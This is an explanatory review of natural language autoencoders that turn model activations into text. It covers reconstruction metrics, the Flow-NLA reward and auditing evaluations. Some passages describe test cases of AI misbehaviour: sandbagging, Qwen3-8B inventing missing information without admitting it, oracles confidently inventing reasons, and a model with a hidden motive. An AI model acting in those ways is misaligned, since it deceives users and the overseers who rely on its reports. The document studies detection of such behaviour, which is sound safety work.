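The reconstruction score can rise for two reasons, because both halves of an NLA are training. The verbalizer may be putting more information into the text, or the reconstructor may be getting better at using the same text. Lek and colleagues tested this in a Qwen2.5-7B run with a modified reward. A frozen reconstructor scored 0.466 on explanations from update 200 and 0.332 on those from the start, so the text itself had improved. But the reconstructor that kept training had also adapted specifically to the new text. Over those 200 updates, its score rose by 38.8 units on the later explanations and by only 5.7 on the initial ones. Part of the rise in a normal training curve therefore probably comes from the reconstructor adapting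 to the verbalizer's current output.

### Layer, corpus, normalisation and length

Activations vary more at some layers than at others, so the same error can give different FVEs. An error of 0.18 gives an FVE of 0.70 if the variance is 0.60 but 0.40 if the variance is 0.30. Some layers are also harder to reconstruct. On the Phi-4 card, which covers one verbalizer used at many layers, the mean-centred cosine rises from 0.42 at layer 4 to 0.69 at layer 19. *Exploring generalization in NLA's*, a replication posted on LessWrong, tested a verbalizer trained on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B with activations from all 28 layers. FVE peaked at layer 20 and stayed positive from layer 10 to layer 25. At the first two layers and the last one, the explanations did no better than explanations of other texts. Rescaling the activations to a common length hardly changed FVE at each layer, so the mismatch was in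 their direction.

FVE depends on the corpus, which determines the mean and the variance. Chats and web pages have different average activations, so a mixture of them has more variance than either kind alone. Suppose that this difference accounts for a quarter of the variance in a mixture. An explanation that identifies only the kind of text then lets the reconstructor output the right group average, which gives an FVE of 0.25. On web pages alone, the same explanation would score 0. This can distort comparisons between the Claude NLAs and the open ones, because Anthropic used about 95% pretraining-like text for the Claude NLAs but equal parts of chat and web text in reinforcement learning for the open ones.

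Normalisation removes differences in length between activations, so that each counts equally. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that lengths vary considerably across models, token positions and finetuned versions. Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces vectors far longer than the rest. Without normalisation, a vector ten times the usual length could contribute a hundred times as much to the squared error, and a few such vectors might determine the score.

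Longer explanations can hold more information, so two explainers are comparable only at the same explanation length. Anthropic's verbalizers write up to about 500 tokens per activation, while those of Lek and colleagues and ceselder stop at 150. An interactive demonstration, *NLA v3*, shows the effect of length by plotting the FVE that a reconstructor reaches from the first line of an explanation, the first two lines, and so on. Its developer trained the verbalizer with random cut-offs between 1 and 120 tokens so that it would put the most useful content first.

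With no limit on length, the verbalizer could try to copy the whole passage. The reconstructor is built from the target model's own early layers, so it could then recompute the activation without any interpretation in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out complete copying by training on passages longer than the limit, but a short extract can still preserve much of the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the source text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. One of their NLAs, which receives activations from twelve positions, reached about 0.8. An FVE in the 0.60s, which would count as success for an NLA, can therefore come from copied text that contains no explanation.

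FVE is therefore a poor way to rank explainers of different target models, even when the corpus and the relative depth of the layer are the same. The three Claude NLAs shared both, but their training budgets differed, as did the shape of their target models' activations. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than either Haiku NLA throughout training but did best on four of the five tests of informativeness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the target models make this result hard to interpret too. FVE is more useful for following one NLA over training, and they use it this way when they plot test results against FVE instead of training steps. It also seems to be useful for comparing closely related models, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences* reports little loss of FVE when an NLA trained on one model describes the activations of a lightly finetuned version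 of that model.

### Reconstruction as a lower bound on information

Researchers sometimes describe reconstruction as a measure of how much information the text carries about the activation. This is correct in a specific sense. The mutual information $I(h;z)$ between activation and explanation is the average reduction in uncertainty about $h$ from learning $z$. We can write it as

$$I(h;z) = H(h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(h \mid z)\big]$$

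where $H(h)$ is the uncertainty before anyone reads the explanation and $p(h \mid z)$ is the true distribution of activations that lead to that explanation. Nobody knows this distribution, but a reconstructor can supply an approximation, $q(h \mid z)$. On average, an approximation never gives the actual activations a higher log-likelihood than the true distribution does, so

$$I(h;z) \ge H(h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(h \mid z)\big]$$

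A better reconstructor brings the right-hand side closer to the true information. Lek and colleagues point out that the ordinary NLA reward fits this scheme. For vectors of length one, the negative squared error is $2\,\hat h \cdot h - 2$. Up to scale and a constant, this is the log-likelihood of a distribution on the sphere that peaks at $\hat h$ and falls off equally in every direction. Because $H(h)$ does not depend on the explainer, a lower error means a higher guaranteed minimum of information, but calculating that minimum in bits requires an estimate of $H(h)$.

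A retrieval test by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also provides direct evidence that the text identifies activations. The descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about ten bits of information. Chalnev took the result mostly as a sign that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

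Chalnev's caution is justified because the bound concerns what the reconstructor can extract. Mutual information depends only on which explanations go with which activations. If an NLA wrote "Tudor England" for every passage about Joseon Korea, and vice versa, the reconstructor would learn the swap. The error and the mutual information would be the same as with the correct labels, but a human reader would be wrong every time. Real NLAs can also score well with bad text. One that started from implausible claims finished at an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version.

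Squared error also weights each fact by how far it moves the vector, which may have little to do with how much a reader would care about it. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question shifts the activation by 0.03 in one direction or the other. This contributes only 0.0009 to a variance of 0.60, so stating the answer correctly raises FVE by 0.0015. An extra phrase about the genre could easily raise FVE more. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this as one possible reason why some of their test results got worse late in training while the reconstruction reward was still improving.

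### The conditional-mean limit

Lek and colleagues found a further limitation, which applies even to a perfect reconstructor. They consider all the activations that could have led to a given explanation $z$ and ask what single vector $u$ of length one would be the best prediction. For one activation $h$, also of length one, the squared error is

$$\lVert h - u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2 - 2\,h \cdot u = 2 - 2\,h \cdot u$$

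Averaging over the possible activations replaces $h$ with their mean, $\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$, and gives $2 - 2\,\mu(z) \cdot u$. The error is smallest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, in which case $\mu(z) \cdot u$ equals the length of $\mu(z)$. The best achievable error is therefore

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

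The activations consistent with an explanation affect the error only through their mean. If the explanation determines the activation completely, this conditional mean has length one and the error is 0. If the possible activations cancel out, the mean has length zero and the error is 2, whatever the reconstructor outputs.

They illustrate this with activations in two dimensions that are equally likely to point right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ or down $(0,-1)$. Without an explanation, the mean is $(0,0)$ and the best error is 2. Suppose the explanation is the single word "horizontal". It rules out up and down, which gives one bit of information. But right and left still average to $(0,0)$, so the best error is still 2 and the word does not improve the verbalizer's score.

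Other text with exactly one bit of information can receive a high reward. "Right or up" also leaves two of the four directions, but their mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 0.71, and the lowest achievable error falls to 0.59. The reward therefore depends on how close together the remaining possibilities are as well as on how many remain.

The complete description "horizontal, pointing right" would reduce the error to 0, but it is difficult to learn. When GRPO compares a candidate that contains only "horizontal" with an uninformative one, an ideal reconstructor gives both the same expected reward, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for the partial description. The example is idealised, since activations with thousands of dimensions need not come in opposite pairs. The derivation also doesn't show how often useful text in a real NLA leaves the mean unchanged.

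### The Flow-NLA reward

To credit such text, Lek and colleagues replace point reconstruction with denoising, in a variant that they call Flow-NLA. They mix each activation with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

The reconstructor receives the noisy vector $x$ and the explanation, and must predict the noise in $x$. This is equivalent to predicting the activation, since either can be calculated from the other and $x$. An explanation is useful here if it helps the reconstructor distinguish between activations that are plausible given $x$.

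In the two-dimensional example, the true activation is right, $(1,0)$, and the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal. After undoing the scaling by $a$, the noisy vector is $(0.55, 0.5)$. Without an explanation, the probability that this vector came from right is about 0.51, and the probability that it came from up is about 0.44. The best estimate is a compromise near $(0.48, 0.41)$, which has a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal", which was worthless for point reconstruction, rules out up. The probability of right rises to about 0.95, the best estimate moves to $(0.91, 0)$, and the squared error drops below 0.01.

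One noise level isn't enough. With hardly any noise, $x$ reveals the activation and the explanation makes no difference. With nothing but noise, the task reduces to point reconstruction and only the mean matters again. The reward therefore adds up the noise-prediction error over a wide range of levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\big\rVert^2\, d\lambda$$

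Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\lambda = \log(a^2/b^2)$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio ranges from about 1:3,000 to 3,000:1. Lek and colleagues found that about 96% of the variation that ranks candidate explanations came from values of $\lambda$ between −4 and 4.

The factor of one half and the even weighting of $\lambda$ let the total be interpreted as information. By the I-MMSE relation from information theory, if the denoisers are ideal, the expected improvement in $R$ from having the explanation equals the information the explanation carries about the activation at the least noisy level, minus what it carries at the noisiest level. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" distinguishes two equally likely pairs, and the noise at the two ends of the range hardly affects the calculation, so the explanation improves $R$ by approximately $\log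 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or one bit. $R$ is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the activation, up to a term that doesn't depend on the explanation. It therefore has the same basis as the ordinary reward, but uses a reconstructor that can represent several separate possibilities.

An earlier attempt by Lek and colleagues shows why FVE could not have detected the problem. It used a reward that compared the true activation with samples generated by the reconstructor. During that run, FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but the spread of the samples outside the 64 main directions of variation fell from 96% to 78% of the correct value. The reconstructor was getting better at predicting the mean, while its samples became too narrowly spread around it. With the final reward, the spread settled at the correct value.

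On the three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in informativeness, while false claims grew less than under the ordinary reward. Flow-NLA still rewards explanations only for predicting activations, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour wording that the source text does not support.

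## Whether readers can recover known facts from explanations as training proceeds

A rising FVE shows that the reconstructor gets more information from the text, but a person may not. To test whether people do, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues base their claim that explanations grow more informative on five sets of such questions, which they ask repeatedly as an NLA trains.

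### The design of the test

A judge receives the explanation of an activation, but not the input, and answers a question about a fact the researchers already know. The score is usually the share of questions the judge answers correctly, and researchers compare scores across successive checkpoints of the same NLA.

Suppose the inputs are 100 court chronicles, half from Joseon Korea and half from Ming China, and the judge must use each explanation to decide which country the text is about. An early explanation might mention only "a formal chronicle of court politics", so the judge has to guess. If 60 explanations name the right country and the judge guesses on the other 40, the expected score is 80%. If training raises the number that name the right country to 80, the expected score is 90%. The number of useful explanations rises by a third, but the score rises by only ten points because the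 judge would, on average, have guessed correctly for half of the 20 texts whose explanations improved.

The verbalizer never receives the passage, so a score well above chance means information about the passage reached the judge through the activation. A low score is harder to interpret, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list three possible reasons for it: the activation may lack the information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer.

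### Anthropic's five evaluations

One setting concerns user traits, such as gender or occupation. A reader can infer the trait from the conversation, and the judge has to find it in the explanation. A typical question would be "What is the user's occupation?" If a user asks how to adjust a lesson plan for a class of nine-year-olds, the judge can answer this question from an explanation that mentions a primary school teacher, but not from one that mentions only a polite request for advice.

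Another evaluation, Classification, requires sorting inputs into categories. One of the paper's example questions about an activation, "What language is this text in?", is of this type.

CoT Hints, named for chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), is less direct. Bazzani and Mossing describe a task in which the target model reads a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square marks the correct option every time in some transcripts and an incorrect option every time in others. The judge has to work out from the explanation which kind of transcript the model read. The transcript never states this, so the target model has to notice it by comparing the marked options with what it knows. If the explanation only quoted the last question, the judge would have to solve that question to tell whether the square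 marks the right answers.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. The Safety Sandbagging evaluation apparently tests whether an explanation reveals that an assistant gave a particular answer for ethical reasons. One item involves a request about bypassing electronic locks. In a version for models that answer questions about activations, the researchers ask, "Why did the assistant answer with this?"

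Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a capable language model would probably do well on all five tasks if it could read the whole input. They use the tasks to compare NLAs, especially checkpoints of a single NLA, and do not claim that the tasks require one.

### The curves for the three Claude models

Scores improved on all the evaluations for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. All three NLAs used the same warm-start and reinforcement learning data, but the researchers chose the number of steps, compute per step and other settings separately for each. They describe the three curves as independent demonstrations, not a controlled comparison between models.

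Some of the gains were small. On Classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. After the warm start, the judge could already classify most inputs from the explanations, and reinforcement learning removed about a sixth of the remaining errors. A gain this small could be partly due to sampling error. With 1,000 independent items per checkpoint, a three-point difference would be slightly less than two standard errors, and with 200 items it would be less than one. Testing the same items at both checkpoints would make the comparison more precise. The gain would be weak evidence by itself, but it is meaningful as part of a consistent pattern across tasks and models.

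We can't tell from the score whether 86% is close to the limit. The judge could do better with the full text, but the activation at one token may not contain enough information to classify every input. Training a probe on the same activations would help. If the probe also reached about 87%, the explanations would already convey nearly everything a simple classifier can extract. If it reached 99%, they would be leaving out a good deal.

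The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four of the five evaluations despite having the lowest FVE, possibly because the verbalizer starts as a copy of its target model. A stronger target may represent an occupation or a misleading hint more clearly, and its copy may be better at describing activations. Either effect would improve the judge's answers without improving reconstruction. This result is consistent with the claim about training, which compares each NLA with its own earlier checkpoints.

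### Plotting scores against FVE

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plot evaluation scores against FVE instead of training steps because the three training budgets differ. This puts the models on one scale but compresses late training, because FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The second half of a run is a single doubling of the step count. If each doubling adds 0.04 and the full run raises FVE by 0.35, that half takes up only about a ninth of the horizontal axis. A long plateau there would look short, and a slow decline could look like a small fluctuation.

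An upward slope on such a plot also doesn't show that better reconstruction makes explanations more informative. Both quantities rise during training, so they will rise together even if something else in the training causes the improvement. Informal experiments by the same researchers suggest that the relationship depends on the training method. When they removed the logarithm from the reward, training converged more slowly and scores on the chain-of-thought task were slightly lower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

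There is also only one run per model. Reinforcement learning can give different results with a different random seed, so three runs on three different models cannot show how much of each curve would recur. The general improvement is unlikely to be an accident of the Claude runs, because Lek and colleagues' standard NLAs for three open models also became more useful to a reader during training. Finding out how long the improvement continues would take repeated runs of the same recipe.

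### Tests based on auditing

Bazzani and Mossing carried out such runs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their study is not fully independent, because Dan Mossing co-wrote the original NLA paper and works at Anthropic, and Marco Bazzani worked on the study through the company's fellows programme. They used the open model Qwen3-8B and released their code. Their baseline NLA reads one activation from layer 24. They trained it for 500 iterations of reinforcement learning, each with 256 activations and eight candidate explanations per activation, and ran each main recipe with three seeds.

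The researchers designed their main evaluations around auditing, which means investigating a model for undesirable behaviour. An auditor wants to learn things the model can't or won't report itself, so the researchers looked for facts of that kind.

**Latent knowledge.** These tests concern facts about an author that help a model predict the next word but that an assistant has probably not learned to state. There are three sets of documents:

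- 901 blog posts by authors aged 10–19, 20–29, or 30 and over
- 996 prose excerpts from 1700–1780, 1780–1860 or 1860–1920
- 849 English essays by writers with one of nine first languages

The researchers removed documents that state or directly imply the answer. The NLA explains activations at four to eight random positions per document, and Claude Opus 4.8 reads the explanations and lists the distinct claims they make about the author. An explanation mentioning a "Victorian novel" would fit both of the later periods, so would earn only partial credit. Repeating a claim earns nothing extra, and the judge isn't allowed to reconcile conflicting claims. A verbalizer therefore can't improve its score by listing every possible answer. The final score averages accuracy over the classes, so guessing would get about 33% on age and on period, and about 11% on first language.

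To check that this knowledge is latent, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute using 32 different prompts. For almost every prompt, the model was more accurate when reading NLA explanations than when reading the document, although Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone.

The **hint influence** task resembles CoT Hints but has a different target. Qwen3-8B sees 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with an incorrect option marked. When it picks the marked option, the judge has to decide whether the hint caused the mistake or whether the model would have made it anyway. To find out which is true, the researchers ask the question five times with the misleading hint and five times without it. An item counts as influenced if the model answers correctly without the hint, and as uninfluenced if it gives the same wrong answer. The researchers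 drop items on which the model's answers are inconsistent and keep 438 of each type, matched for difficulty.

The judge sees an explanation of the activation at the last square, together with 48 other explanations labelled as influenced or uninfluenced, and estimates the probability that the item was influenced. The score is the chance that an influenced item gets a higher probability than an uninfluenced one, so guessing would give 0.5. The labelled examples could let the judge pick up on an incidental pattern in the wording that a person reading a single explanation would never recognize as a sign of influence. A good score would therefore show that the text contains a signal, but not necessarily that it informs an ordinary reader.

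The task in CoT Hints is to tell whether the squares in the transcript mark correct answers. Telling whether a hint influenced the model requires knowing what the model would have done in a different situation, so an NLA could do well on CoT Hints without helping an auditor find out why the model went wrong.

**Fabrication.** The researchers wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or finding a citation, and made them impossible by breaking a tool. They kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. The judge rates each explanation of activations from the invented passage from 0 to 10, based on how strongly it indicates that the information is made up. One explanation, for example, contained the phrase "mock license records". Ratings of 7 or more count as successes, and about 1% of explanations of honest transcripts also reach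 that level. Results varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare training recipes.

The researchers added several simpler tests. Taboo uses 20 versions of Qwen3-8B released by Karvonen and colleagues, each with a secret word. There are 100 prompts for each version, and the judge gets three guesses at the word. In the mathematics test, Qwen3-8B must answer 4,913 problems without writing out any working, and the judge decides whether an explanation mentions a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. In the steering test, the researchers add a vector for one of 58 concepts to the model's activations at layer 12 and check whether the concept appears in the explanation. They also measure what share of the explanations' claims about the text are correct.

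The steering test has the clearest answer key, since the researchers added the concept themselves. The mathematics test has the weakest, because the judge sees the problem and the answers and credits any plausible method, whether or not the model used it. An item also passes if any one of five explanations does. If each explanation independently had a 30% chance of passing, the item would pass 83% of the time.

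### Scores after the first hundred iterations

Scores on every evaluation improved dramatically in the first 100 iterations, and then the curves diverged. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the curves over 12 runs (three seeds for each of four recipes) and found the following changes between iterations 100 and 500.

| Evaluation | What the judge looks for | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | The secret word | Rises for most of training |
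| Steering | The injected concept | Rises for most of training |
| Hint influence | Whether a hint caused the error | No improvement |
| Blog author age | The author's age group | No improvement |
| Historical period | When the text was written | Declines |
| Mathematics | A plausible solution method | Declines |

The early gains support the original claim and extend it to tasks not in Anthropic's first paper. The improvement also recurs across seeds. The later results limit the claim, because reconstruction kept improving while explanations became less useful for identifying a period or a solution method.

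Bazzani and Mossing consider three explanations for the lack of further progress. The first is that the activations may not contain the information. This might explain the hint results, since the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a separate study in which several interpretability methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Age may also be weakly represented, since even Opus 4.8, reading the posts themselves, was much worse at judging a blogger's age than at identifying a period or a first language.

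Missing information can't explain the declines, because the same NLAs described the period and the methods better earlier in training. The second possibility is that the reward favours other content, so training gradually replaces a remark about the century with, say, a phrase copied from the passage.

The third possibility is that the reward does favour the information but the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report it. This fits taboo and steering, where more training continued to help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a related gain. A verbalizer given the difference between a finetuned taboo model's activations and the original model's recovered the secret word for most of the taboo models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved recovery for taboo models left out of training.

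None of this shows that the Claude NLAs' explanations started to become less informative at some point in training, since the target models, data and budgets were different and the researchers reported improvement on all their tasks. But someone who trains an NLA until its FVE stops rising can't assume that the last checkpoint is the most informative.

### Extensions to more layers and positions

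Bazzani and Mossing also changed what the verbalizer receives and how they reward it, which helps separate the possible reasons for low scores. If an explanation improves when the verbalizer receives additional activations, the information was either missing from the original vector or harder to read there.

The baseline NLA trains only on layer 24, but for six of the taboo models it named the secret word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer. The researchers therefore trained a verbalizer that receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one position, while the reconstructor still recovers only layer 24. The new NLA was better at naming those six words and at noticing injected concepts, and it did about as well as the baseline or better on the other tests. The improvement on injected concepts is unsurprising because the researchers inject them at layer 12, which the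 new verbalizer can read fairly directly. Having the reconstructor recover five layers instead of one brought no clear benefit.

**Earlier positions.** The next version also receives a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier tokens:

$$z(t) = \sum_{s<t} w_s\, W_V h(s), \qquad w_s \propto \exp\!\big(\tau \cos(h(t),\, W_K h(s))\big)$$

Here $h(t)$ is the activation to be explained, $h(s)$ is an earlier one, and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ and the number $\tau$ are learned. Earlier tokens get more weight if their transformed activations point in a similar direction to the current one. This improved the historical period score and left the others roughly unchanged. Evidence of a text's period is probably spread over many words, so a single activation may hold only part of it.

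An alternative design, which gives the verbalizer 12 consecutive activations directly, also improved the period score. However, its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. The other evaluations showed no clear harm from this copying, apart from worse taboo scores early in training.

**A reward for accurate claims.** For 50 more iterations, Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the researchers added the result to the reward:

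$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

A score $s$ of 5 leaves the reward unchanged, while a 9 adds $\beta$ and a 1 subtracts it. The researchers set $\beta$ so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The share of correct claims rose substantially, and only the steering test results declined meaningfully. The same model supplied this accuracy reward and graded the claims afterwards, so some of the measured gain could come from the verbalizer adapting to that model's grading.

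Applying the accuracy reward throughout training worked badly because it reduced false claims mainly by making the explanations vague. For an announcement offering Cornell gift cards to students of Korean, the baseline placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the long-term accuracy reward described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". A reader couldn't identify the university from either explanation, though only the baseline's would mislead them. With the short 50-iteration phase, the judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

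The researchers combined the extra layers, the earlier positions and the short accuracy phase into what they call the improved NLA. It beat the baseline on most evaluations, but the scores for hint influence and blog author age did not improve. Longer training had not improved those two scores either, which makes it more plausible that the activations contain little of the relevant information.

**Averaged activations.** A separate version reduces the compute needed for long transcripts by explaining the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations at once, instead of every token. Whether averaging helps depends on how widely the information is spread. A signal at only one of 16 positions shrinks to a sixteenth of its size in the average, while a signal at all 16 keeps its full size and much of the unrelated content cancels out. Bazzani and Mossing observed both cases. The secret word in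 taboo appears mostly in explanations of the token that opens the assistant's turn, so scores fell as the window grew. Signs of fabrication appear throughout the invented passage, so detection improved until the window extended beyond it. Training on averaged activations improved taboo and steering scores for wide windows. It also improved taboo scores for single activations, but the researchers do not know why.

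### Activation oracles built from NLA checkpoints

If reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer better at reading activations, its later checkpoints should be better starting points for other tasks that involve reading them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by turning Opus 4.6 verbalizers into activation oracles, which answer specific questions about an activation. They finetuned checkpoints from four points in training on the same questions and answers, then tested the resulting oracles on versions of the NLA evaluations in which the oracle answers the question directly.

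All of these oracles did better than one that started from plain Opus 4.6, but later checkpoints were not steadily better than earlier ones. The checkpoint from the end of the warm start sometimes beat those that had gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried a starting point that needs less compute, a model called PastLens that is trained to reproduce up to 50 tokens preceding an activation. It often did about as well, but on CoT Hints, versions trained on two or three million examples tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

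This weakens the interpretation that the rising curves reflect a deeper ability to interpret activations. The verbalizer may already be able to read most of the relevant information after the warm start, and reinforcement learning may mainly change which information it writes down. The explanations would still become more informative, which is all the original claim requires.

The oracle experiment is too noisy to establish this. All the oracles were trained on a single narrow dataset, which may have hidden or erased differences between the checkpoints. Simple rewordings of a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. For Safety Sandbagging, one rewording changed "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which suggests the answer. The oracles also confidently invented reasons. In the case about electronic locks,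 one attributed the assistant's answer to a brand name being memorable.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found evidence, in an experiment with edited text, that an oracle's correct answers about why a reasoning model abandons a line of thought mostly restated nearby keywords. On topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle's answers came largely from its own pretraining knowledge. An oracle's score can therefore rise because it gets better at guessing, or stay flat because guessing already works.

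### Question wording, token positions and choice of tasks

Question wording affects oracles, but in the main NLA evaluations it can affect only the judge, because the verbalizer never receives the question. The judge's instructions also matter. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's tests use different rules for guesses and conflicting claims. Even if these rules stay fixed, they may affect some checkpoints more than others. A rule that accepts the best of five explanations, for instance, favours a checkpoint whose explanations vary more.

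The choice of token can affect whether readers recover a fact more than a few hundred training steps do. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 taboo models, made by finetuning four base models to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations stated the secret word at only 14% to 27% of token positions. If each explanation had an independent 20% chance of containing the word, at least one of ten would contain it 89% of the time. Real positions are not independent, however. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences*, the most informative positions come before the user's prompt, so the score depends on which positions are read as well as how many.

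A flat curve at one token could therefore mean that the researchers are reading the wrong position, and a rising curve could mean that the verbalizer has improved mainly on tokens of that kind. The choice of layer can affect the curve in the same way. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motive, explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive increasingly often over training, while those from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network did not mention it.

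The choice of tasks also affects how far the conclusion generalizes. Inferring an occupation or classifying a document is close to the warm-start training, which uses summaries that describe topic, genre and context. An NLA can improve on such tasks by describing the passage more precisely. Identifying a hint's influence is further from that training and closer to what an auditor needs, and performance on it stopped improving after 100 iterations. In these results, the evidence that explanations grow more informative is strongest for facts about the input and for concepts that researchers deliberately put into the model, and weaker for the reasons behind a model's answer.

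## Whether an explanation says more than the input text already does

Most of the facts that judges recover from NLA explanations, such as a user's occupation, are about the input, and anyone could find them by reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this about their five evaluations, which they use only to compare NLAs. It becomes a problem when someone treats a correct explanation as evidence about the target model.

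Suppose an explanation of the "Jos" activation names the king as Jungjong. The target model may have inferred which king the passage is about and stored his name in the activation. The passage may instead have mentioned him earlier, and the verbalizer recovered the word. Or the verbalizer may have identified the purge and supplied the name itself. A judge would mark the answer correct in all three cases.

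### Five controls

Researchers tell these cases apart by changing what the judge or the verbalizer receives. In the table below, which uses invented scores, a judge decides whether each of 100 chronicles comes from Joseon Korea or Ming China. With the real explanations, the judge gets 80% right.

| Control | What the judge reads | Score | What a better result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only the question | 50% | Guesswork and hints in the question |
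| No activation | Text the verbalizer writes without a vector | 50% | The verbalizer's default answers |
| Mismatched activation | The explanation of another passage | 50% | Text vague enough to fit most passages |
| Source alone | The passage | 98% | Mere repetition of the passage |
| Source plus explanation | Both | 98% | Redundancy, if it beats the source alone |

In this example, the rise from 50% to 80% must come from the activation. But a judge who already has the passage learns nothing about the country from the explanation.

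The no-activation control matters most for activation oracles, which can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. It can't detect the problem in the Jungjong case, because the verbalizer needs the vector to identify the purge before it can add the king's name from its training.

An explanation can contain false claims and still easily pass a control that compares it with the explanation of a different activation. In one experiment from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a scorer based on reconstruction error matched explanations to the right activation among 40 candidates 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Swapping in the explanation of a different activation increased the reconstruction's angular error by 23.86 degrees, but swapping in a fluent rival explanation with one falsified claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees.

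The result of the source-alone control depends on which model reads the source. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests of latent knowledge, NLA explanations beat Qwen3-8B's own reading of the documents but not Opus 4.8's. If the judge is a stronger model than the target, the control should also have the judge read the source.

### Benchmarks that models can pass without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied the source-alone control to benchmarks from earlier work. The paper defines privileged information as information someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

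Two methods were tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, with each model used as both target and verbalizer. Patchscopes uses an untrained verbalizer and inserts one activation at each of its layers in turn. An item counts as correct if any output contains the answer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) finetunes the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of all input tokens at one layer. The benchmark has six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. The answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens of the output.

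For comparison, the same models read the original input and the question, with no activations. Averaged over the six tasks, Llama scored 0.64 from the text, 0.64 with LIT and 0.38 with Patchscopes. Ministral scored 0.68, 0.61 and 0.27. LIT scored significantly higher than the text-only models on some tasks, including athletes' sports for Llama (0.84 against 0.76). However, the 20-token limit puts the text-only models at a disadvantage because they tend to give longer answers.

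These results show that a high score on this benchmark is possible without any privileged information. They don't show that the verbalizers ignored the activations, which were their only access to the input. To test whether the verbalizers could be working from recovered text, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct an input from its activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama along with the question. When the reconstruction used activations from every token, Llama also averaged about 0.64.

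Reconstruction was less accurate from a single activation, which is what an NLA receives. Scores ranged from 0.05 for constellations to 0.49 for sports, depending on the inverter and the model that answered. By comparison, Patchscopes scored only 0.06 to 0.16 when restricted to one pair of layers.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a different set of questions. A Qwen3-4B model trained only to reconstruct the source text scored 0.411, close to the 0.433 of a verbalizer trained on questions, though a second question-trained method reached 0.516. A model can therefore get much of the score by recovering the text, without learning which details the questions will cover.

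### Verbalizers that answer from their own knowledge

Li and colleagues next created facts that only the target model could have learned. Their PersonaQA data describes fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They finetuned a target model on biographies and interviews of these people, then tested whether a verbalizer that had not been trained on this material could report the attributes from the target's activations.

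In the first version, the attributes fit stereotypes associated with the names, and LIT identified the country 72% of the time with Llama. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and accuracy on country fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests it was guessing from the names. In the third version, both the names and the attributes were invented fantasy words. Neither method got any answers right on the six attributes, although separate tests confirmed that the target had learned them.

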